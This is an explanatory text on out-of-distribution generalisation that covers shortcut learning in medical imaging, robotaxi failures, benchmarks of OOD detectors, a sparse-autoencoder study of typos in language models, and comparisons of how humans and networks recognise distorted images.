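One of the clearest cases of a shortcut that nobody put in the data on purpose comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and used X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. The three collections held about 158,000 X-rays in all.

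At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Identifying which hospital an X-ray came from would therefore give a network a lot of information about the likely diagnosis, even if it used nothing from the image of the lungs.

The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data, a rule that scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets 0.861, because about nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about one in five of those without it.

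Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of two hospitals. Useful clues came partly from the corners of the image, where technicians place a metal marker to show left and right.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, the highest of any network in the study. On X-rays from Indiana, its AUC fell to 0.815. To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers selected training sets with controlled rates. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original two hospitals. When one had ten times the rate of the other, it did better at the original two but not in Indiana.

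This second experiment makes the case convincing because the researchers switched the shortcut on and off. A drop in performance at a new hospital could otherwise have many causes, such as sicker patients or careless labels. The experiment also qualifies the toy experiments' lesson that variety helps. Adding a second hospital made the data more varied but also created a new shortcut, because the hospital now predicted the disease. Using that shortcut would have improved the network's score on an ordinary in-distribution test.

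The network gave a different answer from the one a radiologist would give for some patients in Indiana. It classified many patients at Mount Sinai correctly, but its designers meant it to base its answers on the lungs, and in these cases it did not.

Testing a model at one outside hospital helps, but the results on tumour slides suggest that it may not be enough. Models that performed almost equally well on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from excellent to useless at the new one. A good result for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about the next version, even if the developers change only the random starting point.

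### Robotaxis in a flood

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle.

In November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. The water was up to three feet deep in places and covered two lanes of Oak Street, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several robotaxis couldn't find a way through and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo temporarily paused its service in the city.

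It is not obvious what people would have expected the car to do. No sensible driver goes into three feet of water, so the designers may have intended it to stop. But a sensible driver would then turn round or let others pass, and a car that just stays in its lane does neither. The other drivers on the street presumably expected it to move.

Earlier that year, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) adds that one car with passengers inside drove over a lit firework, though nobody was hurt. Almost any human driver would have stopped, whereas the cars in the flood were too hesitant to be useful.

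The news reports don't establish that either case was an OOD failure, although floods and lit fireworks are surely rare in driving data. A driverless car combines trained networks with maps, hand-written rules and remote staff, and any of these could have caused the trouble. The car may have recognised the water but had no good rule for what to do next.

Reports like these show that a failure is possible in full traffic, even after years of testing. They can also reveal problems that no benchmark includes. A benchmark scores one image at a time, but the cars in a fleet share their software. A situation that causes one car to fail may therefore cause dozens to fail on the same evening, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake.

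Field reports can't show how common failures are. For that we would need to know how many flooded streets the cars encountered, how many they handled well, and how human drivers did on the same streets. Reporters hear about the car that blocks Oak Street but not the one that took another route. Actual counts may give quite a different picture. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that, according to Waymo's own data, its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. It also describes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both can be true, since a fleet can be safer than human drivers on an average trip and still fail in ways that people rarely do.

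## Tests of whether networks can recognise unfamiliar inputs

The robotaxis in the San Francisco flood may have recognised the water and still responded badly. Conversely, a network can label a cartoon dog correctly without indicating in its output that the cartoon is unlike its training photographs. Engineers therefore usually add a separate component, called an OOD detector, to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. If the input seems too unfamiliar, the system can withhold its answer or pass the input to a person.

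In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether we can predict when a trained classifier will get an input wrong, and when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They used the same score for both predictions, and researchers still disagree about which of the two a detector should make.

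### Three ways to score an input

Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the highest probability as its score and treats a low score as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

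Suppose a network trained to classify cats, dogs and trucks gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. Another image gets (9, 6, 5). Every logit is 5 higher, which multiplies every exponential by about 148. The division cancels this factor, and the probability of "cat" is again 0.94. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so this detector can't distinguish the two images.

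The energy score keeps the overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it in its simplest form as

E = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₖ)

where z₁ to zₖ are the logits. The two images have energies of about −4.07 and −9.07. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of the training examples, so the detector treats the second image as more familiar. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. A familiar image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

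A third kind of detector ignores the logits and measures distance between features, the numbers a network computes just before its logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe a simple version:

1. Run every training image through the network, record its features (512 numbers in their CIFAR-10 network), and rescale each list of features to length 1.
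2. Do the same for the new image, and measure its distance from every training image.
3. Take the distance to the k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.
4. Reject the new image if this distance is above the threshold.

An older method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's features are from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much features normally vary in each direction. It assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, but Sun and colleagues found that real features fail a statistical test of this assumption. Their own method does not assume this, and researchers still use it, for example in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025).

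All three detectors can set their threshold using familiar data alone. Researchers typically choose it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

### Mixing familiar and foreign images

To test a detector, researchers usually mix images from the network's own test set with images from a foreign dataset and check how well the detector's scores separate the two. One common measure is the AUROC, which is the AUC from the pneumonia study under another name. Here it is the probability that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random foreign one, so guessing gives 50%. Another measure, FPR95, is the share of foreign images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

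Sun and colleagues compared several detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network. The table shows FPR95, where lower is better.

| Detector | House numbers | Scenes | Average of five foreign datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

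Mahalanobis distance and energy perform almost equally well on average, but Mahalanobis distance is excellent at detecting images of house numbers and nearly useless at detecting scenes. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't rely on the average.

How much a method appears to improve detection also depends on the measure. In tests by Liu and colleagues, replacing the softmax score with an energy score cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of textures, FPR95 improved while AUROC got worse. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold, while AUROC takes all thresholds into account.

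Neither measure depends on how common foreign images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are foreign and the detector has an FPR95 of 29%. It rejects 71 of the foreign images but also 495 familiar ones, so about seven in eight of its rejections are wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledge that AUROC isn't ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and also report a measure that takes the proportions into account.

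Unfamiliar datasets also differ in how hard they are to detect. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. Their softmax detector separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the figure was only 61% for blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

### Why networks are confident about strange inputs

When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. This is partly because softmax divides 100% among the classes the network knows, with no share for "none of these", and its exponential turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Although the 91% is misleading as a measure of confidence, the top probability still separated noise from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

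ReLU networks can also be overconfident for a mathematical reason, which is that their outputs continue in straight lines far from the training data. Suppose a network has two classes, whose logits start at zero and grow by 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of distance. At distance 10 the logits differ by 2, which gives a top probability of 0.88. At distance 50 they differ by 10, and the probability is 0.99995. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that under a mild condition the top probability approaches 1 in almost every direction. In this example the energy also falls from about −3.1 to −15, so the energy detector would treat the more distant input as more familiar.

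The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but for these Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give every class the same probability on noise. This also reduced its confidence on images from unrelated datasets. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular form prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, because in ReLU networks the extra class eventually dominates the others there. But an image of a fox is not far from images of cats and dogs in this sense, so a network trained on cats and dogs may still be confident that the fox is a dog.

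### Reject the answers people would reject

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that the usual test doesn't match a detector's purpose, which is to keep people from relying on bad answers. The test counts the network's whole validation set as in-distribution, including images the network misclassifies, so a detector scores higher for accepting those errors. The out-of-distribution images usually come from new classes, which leaves out familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a blurred photograph or a sketch. Treating all such images as out-of-distribution would also be wrong, because networks classify many of them correctly.

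They propose that "in-distribution" should refer to the distribution of training images on which the model's answer meets human expectation. A detector should accept inputs that the model answers as people expect and reject the rest, whether the mismatch comes from a new class, a change in appearance or an ordinary mistake. In practice, they use the dataset's human-made labels to represent human expectation.

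They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% or 99% of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The detection error rate is the share of all test images on which the detector either rejects a correct classification or accepts a wrong one. For example, suppose the network classifies 700 of 1,000 test images correctly. If the detector rejects 50 of those 700 and accepts 120 of the other 300, its error rate is 170/1,000, or 17%.

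Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors on 45 networks and eight collections of images. Four collections contained only classes the networks had not been trained on, so every answer a network gave was wrong and the detector should have rejected every image. The other four were the ordinary ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2, artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, and artistic renditions such as sketches and cartoons.

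Applying even a small part of this proposal reversed the ranking of two detectors. The usual test, run on a standard image network called ResNet-50, used the four new-class collections as foreign data. In that test, the softmax detector's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than that of GradNorm, a newer method that uses the gradients of the loss. When only correctly classified validation images counted as in-distribution, the softmax detector's FPR95 was 16.6 points better than GradNorm's.

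The next table shows average error rates under the full evaluation, with the threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified training images. SENet154 is another convolutional network, and Swin-B and ViT-B16 are transformers. ViM is a detector that combines features and logits.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | Swin-B | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 31.6% | 28.7% | 25.9% | 24.9% |
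| Energy | 39.6% | 36.7% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 24.8% | 29.9% | 24.3% |
| GradNorm | 48.4% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 23.1% |
| ViM | 46.7% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 23.9% |

The softmax detector is best on only one of these four networks, but it never does badly, whereas several newer methods do very well on one network and fail on another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that researchers may have overestimated progress in OOD detection since 2016, and that a detector should come with a recommendation of which network to use it on.

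However, the average error rate is a crude measure. A detector that rejects everything makes no errors on the four new-class collections, and on the others its error rate equals the network's accuracy. For ResNet-50 that accuracy averages roughly 56%, judging by the error rates of detectors that accepted almost everything. The overall average would therefore be about 28%, lower than the softmax detector's 31.6%. With the stricter threshold, which accepts 95% of the correctly classified training images, the softmax detector gets 22.1% and beats the detector that rejects everything. But the result depends on how many new-class images the experimenters include.

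### Novelty or error?

A more basic objection is that the proposal replaces detecting novelty with detecting error, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had treated as a separate problem. A cluttered photograph from the original ImageNet counts as "out-of-distribution" if the network gets it wrong, even though it comes from the same source as the training data, and a sketch counts as "in-distribution" if the network gets it right, even by luck. The same picture can also change status when engineers retrain the network.

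The change of task probably explains much of the change in ranking. A low top probability means that the network does not strongly favour any one class, which suggests that its answer may be wrong. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on CIFAR-10, this softmax score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. Its success at rejecting wrong answers is therefore unsurprising, and is only weak evidence that newer methods are no better at detecting novelty.

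Zhu and colleagues are right that many users need to know whether to rely on a program's answer. If a program that names birds rejected every photograph from a new camera, it would discard many correct answers.

But novelty matters even when the network's answer is right. A hospital that installs a new scanner would want to know that its images differ from the training data before errors appear, and a biologist may care more about finding an unknown species than about avoiding a wrong label. Some researchers also regard noticing novelty as the first step in extending values to new situations. A correct answer can also come from a shortcut, as when a network recognises cows by the grass around them. Such a network is right about most cows, so Zhu and colleagues' definition counts those photographs as in-distribution, and their evaluation doesn't reveal that the network may fail on a cow on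 a beach.

The evaluation is a good test of whether a system withholds answers when it should, but calling the accepted inputs "in-distribution" confuses familiar inputs with correctly answered ones. It seems better to give the tests for these two things separate names. Other researchers use human judgement differently, rating an image's unfamiliarity by how difficult people find it.

Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, use human labels to train a system both to classify corrupted inputs from known classes and to reject inputs from new ones. Their method selects a small number of unlabelled inputs encountered in use, and people label each as a known class or as something new. A corrupted photograph of a dog then helps train the classifier to answer "dog", while a photograph of a new kind of object helps train the detector to reject it. Compared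 with the best previous method, this raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 5.8 points and lowered average FPR95 on new classes by 15.2 points. The method requires people to look at the new data, and the detector learns from the kinds of novelty they happened to see.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors have a flaw that small improvements can't fix. Detectors that use distance measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and those that use logits measure how uncertain the network is about which label to choose. Neither kind tests whether the input comes from a different distribution.

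A classifier only has to learn features that separate the classes it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

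To estimate how much of the error comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage ordinary detectors don't have. Even so, with a very large network trained on web images, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult new-class dataset was more than 5 points below perfect. The best ordinary detectors did worse still. Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

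Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best separated a particular foreign dataset, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

Being unsure of an image's label is also different from seeing an unfamiliar image. A network may well be uncertain about a familiar photograph that fits two labels, such as one of a monitor on a desk. A network trained on ImageNet was as certain about unfamiliar photographs of striped textures as about familiar test images. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors that use logits wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

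Li and colleagues also examine several common remedies, including outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images. It does very well on some benchmarks, and in the tests by Liu and colleagues it cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 8.5%. But training that improves detection can also worsen generalisation. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, because the network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images.

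Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". In one test, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Proofs about inputs far from the training data don't cover novel inputs this close to it.

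Their argument still leaves room for existing detectors, many of which separate quite different images well even though they measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. The argument matters most for new classes that resemble the old ones, where people would expect a network to notice the difference but its features may not capture it at all. Li and colleagues partly agree with Zhu and colleagues that detectors don't match their stated purpose. But Zhu and colleagues would change the target to suit the user, while Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

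### Following text as it becomes unfamiliar

It is hard to find a dataset that is certainly unfamiliar to a large language model, because its training text is so broad. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (June 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues instead made text gradually less familiar. They trained a small model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a larger model. They expected the stories to contain no typos. They then added one typo to each of a chosen share of the words, from none to all. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how it split words into pieces.

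To examine the model's internal activity, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activity as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then to rebuild the original activity from that list. If x is the activity and z the list of features, training lowers

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where D is a matrix that turns the features back into activity. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets its weight. Researchers often find that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts, though this method doesn't depend on that.

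If a text is unlike the training data, the autoencoder should need more features to describe the model's activity, rebuild that activity less accurately, or both. The number of active features grew almost linearly with the share of words that had typos. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

Suresh and colleagues combined both signs in a single score, which adds the rebuilding error to the strength of the active features and gives more weight to features that were rarely active in training. They call it an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy that Liu and colleagues compute from logits. Clean stories averaged 527.9, and the same stories with typos in half the words averaged 568.7. Modern poems averaged 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so the score also responds to style.

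With typos in 20% of the words, the new score separated altered from clean text with an AUROC of 81.5%, compared with 76.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 57.3% for entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. With typos in 80% of the words, the new score reached 99.9% and Mahalanobis distance reached 98.2%, so the new score improved more on Mahalanobis distance when the change was subtle.

They also tested larger models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When 5% of the words had typos, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though most of its written reasoning indicated that it had detected the typo. In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell.

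Part of the drop in accuracy may come from memorised questions. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions the models had already seen, Llama's accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3% when 75% of the words had typos. Typos might disrupt the recall of memorised questions more than they disrupt understanding, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The method's results are less clear for the large model, Llama, than for the small one. Llama's training text probably contained many typos, and its scores for clean and altered stories overlapped more. Its autoencoder was also trained on chatbot conversations, not on Llama's training text, so a high score could mean that a text is unlike those conversations, even if it is familiar to Llama. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the researchers didn't have for the OpenAI models.

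Suresh and colleagues extend the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Of the 100 features most closely associated with successful jailbreaks, an average of 10.2 were active in successful attempts and 5.3 in unsuccessful ones. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen the features for that association. A detector that used only the number of extra active features distinguished successful from unsuccessful attempts with 67.8% accuracy, better than guessing but far from reliable. Training Llama to make its features on successful jailbreaks resemble those on unsuccessful ones worked much better, reducing the share of prompts it complied with from 46% to 7%. This is good evidence that the features matter for refusal, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks succeed because they are unfamiliar.

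## People and networks tested on the same images

Most people can read a story with a typo in every fifth word, so a model that makes mistakes because of typos is doing badly at something people find easy. To compare people and networks fairly, researchers have to give both the same inputs and score them the same way. They have done this most thoroughly with distorted photographs.

### Sixteen icons and a fifth of a second

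Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, designed a test that later studies have largely copied. A person sees a distorted photograph for 200 milliseconds, then random noise for another 200 milliseconds, and then clicks on one of 16 icons, such as a dog, a chair or a car. Networks classify photographs with the same distortions into the same 16 categories.

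Two details of the design make the comparison fairer. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and few people could name them all, so the researchers add up the probabilities a network gives to all the breeds and use the sum as its probability for "dog". People also see each image only briefly, followed by noise, which limits the signals their brains send back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. A standard image network has no such feedback because it processes a picture in a single pass.

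Geirhos and colleagues distorted the photographs in twelve ways and collected 82,880 human responses. People and three ImageNet-trained networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with swapped colours. People did slightly better than the networks on low-contrast pictures, and much better on blurred, noisy or rotated ones. As the distortions got stronger, the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. One of them answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise.

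The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. Each network easily beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the training hardly helped with other distortions. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on one was close to guessing on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including one of these noises but not the other, got 11–14% right on the one left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and networks trained on that noise got more than 70%. People, with no special training, got 46% on uniform noise.

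More varied training data did help in the experiments with cars and viewpoints, but the held-out cases there were new combinations of familiar parts, and the missing noise was not. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that people can't have met many of these exact distortions, so it must be possible to generalise well to them. That seems right, although a lifetime of rain, fog and poor television reception may prepare people better than ImageNet's photographs prepare a network.

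### A cat made of elephant skin

In 2019, Geirhos and co-authors tested whether networks rely on shape or texture to recognise objects. They made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. For that picture, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. A network that gives 30 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 10 others has a shape bias of 30/90, or 33%.

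People mostly went by shape, and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture. This is a difference in preference rather than a plain error, since the picture contains both. The difference helps explain the earlier results, because noise and blur destroy fine texture long before they destroy an outline.

Later networks have a shape bias closer to that of people, but *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 networks and found none with a shape bias as strong as people's. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to each other, had a stronger shape bias than most convolutional networks. Some of the networks that came closest to people had gone through adversarial training, which uses correctly labelled pictures altered to fool the network.

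Although the adversarially trained networks shared people's preference for shape, they were worse at handling ordinary distortions, and the stronger their adversarial training, the worse they did. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees, which people can cope with, cut the networks' accuracy by 50%.

### People lose their lead

The 2021 study also compared accuracy on a much larger scale. Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 responses from 90 people on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and twelve distortions of adjustable strength. The best networks matched or beat people on most sets.

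The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Networks of a standard design trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on about one million. Training without labels, which some researchers had hoped would make networks more like people, made almost no difference.

More data may have helped partly because the web already contains blurred and grainy photographs, just as it contains the sketches that CLIP recognises. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions they expected to be very rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of tiny unrelated pictures with matching colours, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen people gave 11,400 responses, this time with 2.5 seconds per picture.

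On three of the distortions, including the mosaics, the best network did about as well as the best person. On the other three, including the stickers, it did far better. People still did better on some of the hardest images, which were photographs broken up into bent vertical lines. The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because it takes the best of several dozen networks in each condition but the best of only 19 people, and a user has to choose one network in advance. But the differences on the stickers and two other distortions are probably too large for this to explain.

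Li and colleagues suspect that the networks succeed by using information that people ignore, such as the background. They also fine-tuned one network on the new distortions, which raised its accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6% and on stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%. The distorted pictures therefore contain a lot of information that the network could use only after training on them, as with the noise in 2018.

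### Do they fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still get completely different pictures wrong. Counting how often both are right or both are wrong can hide this difference, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they have no errors in common.

Error consistency corrects for this. It measures how far two observers err on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

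κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of the pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so we would expect them to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce.

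*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. When both observers have the same accuracy, κ is the share of results one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement. In the example, the network would copy the person's result, right or wrong, on half the pictures and be right or wrong independently on the rest. They would then agree on 50% + 0.5 × 68% = 84% of the pictures.

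In the 2021 study, people's errors overlapped considerably more with other people's than with those of networks. Networks also tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, even when their designs and training methods were quite different. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks had learned the same shortcuts from the same training data. In support, they found that two networks of the same design trained on different data shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same data.

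On five of the seventeen picture sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, people were still more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate a network was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other twelve, networks had overtaken people in accuracy, and the errors of more accurate networks were no more like people's.

Some of this pattern may be due to arithmetic. As Klein and colleagues point out, error consistency can't be high if two observers have very different accuracies. Suppose a person gets 60% of the pictures right and a network gets 95%. Even if the person also fails on every picture the network gets wrong, they agree on only 65%. They would agree on 59% by chance, so κ is at most 0.15. A network that is much better than people must have low error consistency with them. On the five sets where people were ahead, a more accurate network was also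 closer to people's accuracy, which raised its maximum κ.

Measurements of κ are also noisy. With 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results many times on random resamples of the responses. People were still more consistent with each other than with networks, but the intervals for neighbouring networks overlapped so much that most of the ranking was uncertain. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer, with accuracies around 75%.

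Networks have become more accurate since then, but their errors have not become much more human-like. On the new distortions in *LAION-C*, error consistency between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. As before, some of the low values probably come from differences in accuracy.

### Difficulty as a scale

Nobody has a record of everything a person has seen, so researchers can't determine which pictures are OOD for people as they can for a network with a known training set. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues instead measure how much harder a distortion makes pictures for people. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 picture sets from the 2021 study.

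They first convert each person's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. An accuracy of 95.3% becomes 3.0, and 73.1% becomes 1.0. For each distortion at each strength, they then calculate

OOD score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures

If people average 3.0 on undistorted pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.0 on blurred ones, the score is (1.0 − 3.0)/0.5 = −4. The score puts very different distortions on one scale. For example, people found a certain amount of blur about as hard as a certain filter that keeps only fine detail.

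Xu and colleagues divided the scores into four groups by fitting four overlapping bell curves to them. They then compared people with 31 networks of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures with text, as CLIP does.

| Group | Effect on people | Networks whose errors are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Little or none | Not ranked |
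| Near-OOD | Moderate drop in accuracy | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far-OOD | Larger drop, which varies between distortions | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme-OOD | Accuracy no better than guessing | Left out, since there is no human pattern to match |

(The paper's introduction has vision transformers and convolutional networks the other way round, but its results section supports the order given here.)

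The ranking combines error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers chose the same wrong category for the pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. Xu and colleagues average the two measures and divide by the average for pairs of people. If a network scores 0.3 with people and people score 0.5 with each other, its ratio is 0.6. No network came close to the agreement between people.

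They also found that people's errors change as pictures get harder. On near-OOD pictures, people tended to fail on the same ones and often chose the same wrong answer, presumably because the distorted object looked like something else. On far-OOD pictures, errors varied more from person to person. A distortion's difficulty had more influence than its type on which categories people confused.

Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks depend on texture, which mild distortions leave partly intact and severe ones destroy. This fits the texture test, but there are other possible explanations. The vision-language models had trained on far more pictures than most of the other networks, so their advantage may come from the data rather than the design. Convolutional networks may also rank low on the far-OOD pictures because they get so many wrong. If people get half of these pictures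 right and a network is guessing among 16 categories, κ can't exceed 0.125. Each condition also had only four people.

The score is useful for comparing distortions at equal difficulty, but calling it an OOD score is misleading. People did not find photographs turned on their side or sketches significantly harder than undistorted photographs, yet both are clearly OOD for a network trained on upright photographs. An ordinary photograph of a cluttered kitchen can be hard for everyone without being unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues' use of "in-distribution" has a similar problem.

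### More than a glimpse

People rarely have to recognise things under the conditions of these experiments. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more than 200 milliseconds. A radiologist can study a scan for minutes, whereas even *LAION-C* allowed people only 2.5 seconds per picture. The claim that networks now match people is therefore best supported for quick recognition.

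Limiting answers to 16 categories also loses a lot of information. Someone who sees only a grey smear still has to click on an icon, and someone who would have answered "a wolf, or maybe a husky" can only choose "dog". Mistakes within a category are not counted, although confusing an edible mushroom with a poisonous one can matter more than confusing a chair with a bottle. Still pictures also leave out movement, such as the rippling water and the passage of other cars that a driver watches when approaching a flooded street.

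Scoring answers against the category of the original, undistorted photograph also creates a problem. If the contrast is so low that people see nothing, a network that correctly outputs "bear" is succeeding where people fail, like one that finds a tumour most doctors would miss. A network can't both outperform people and agree with them on such pictures, so very high accuracy on severe distortions is poor evidence that it generalises as people do. Whether people's answers should be the standard here is a separate question.

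### Pictures only the network can recognise

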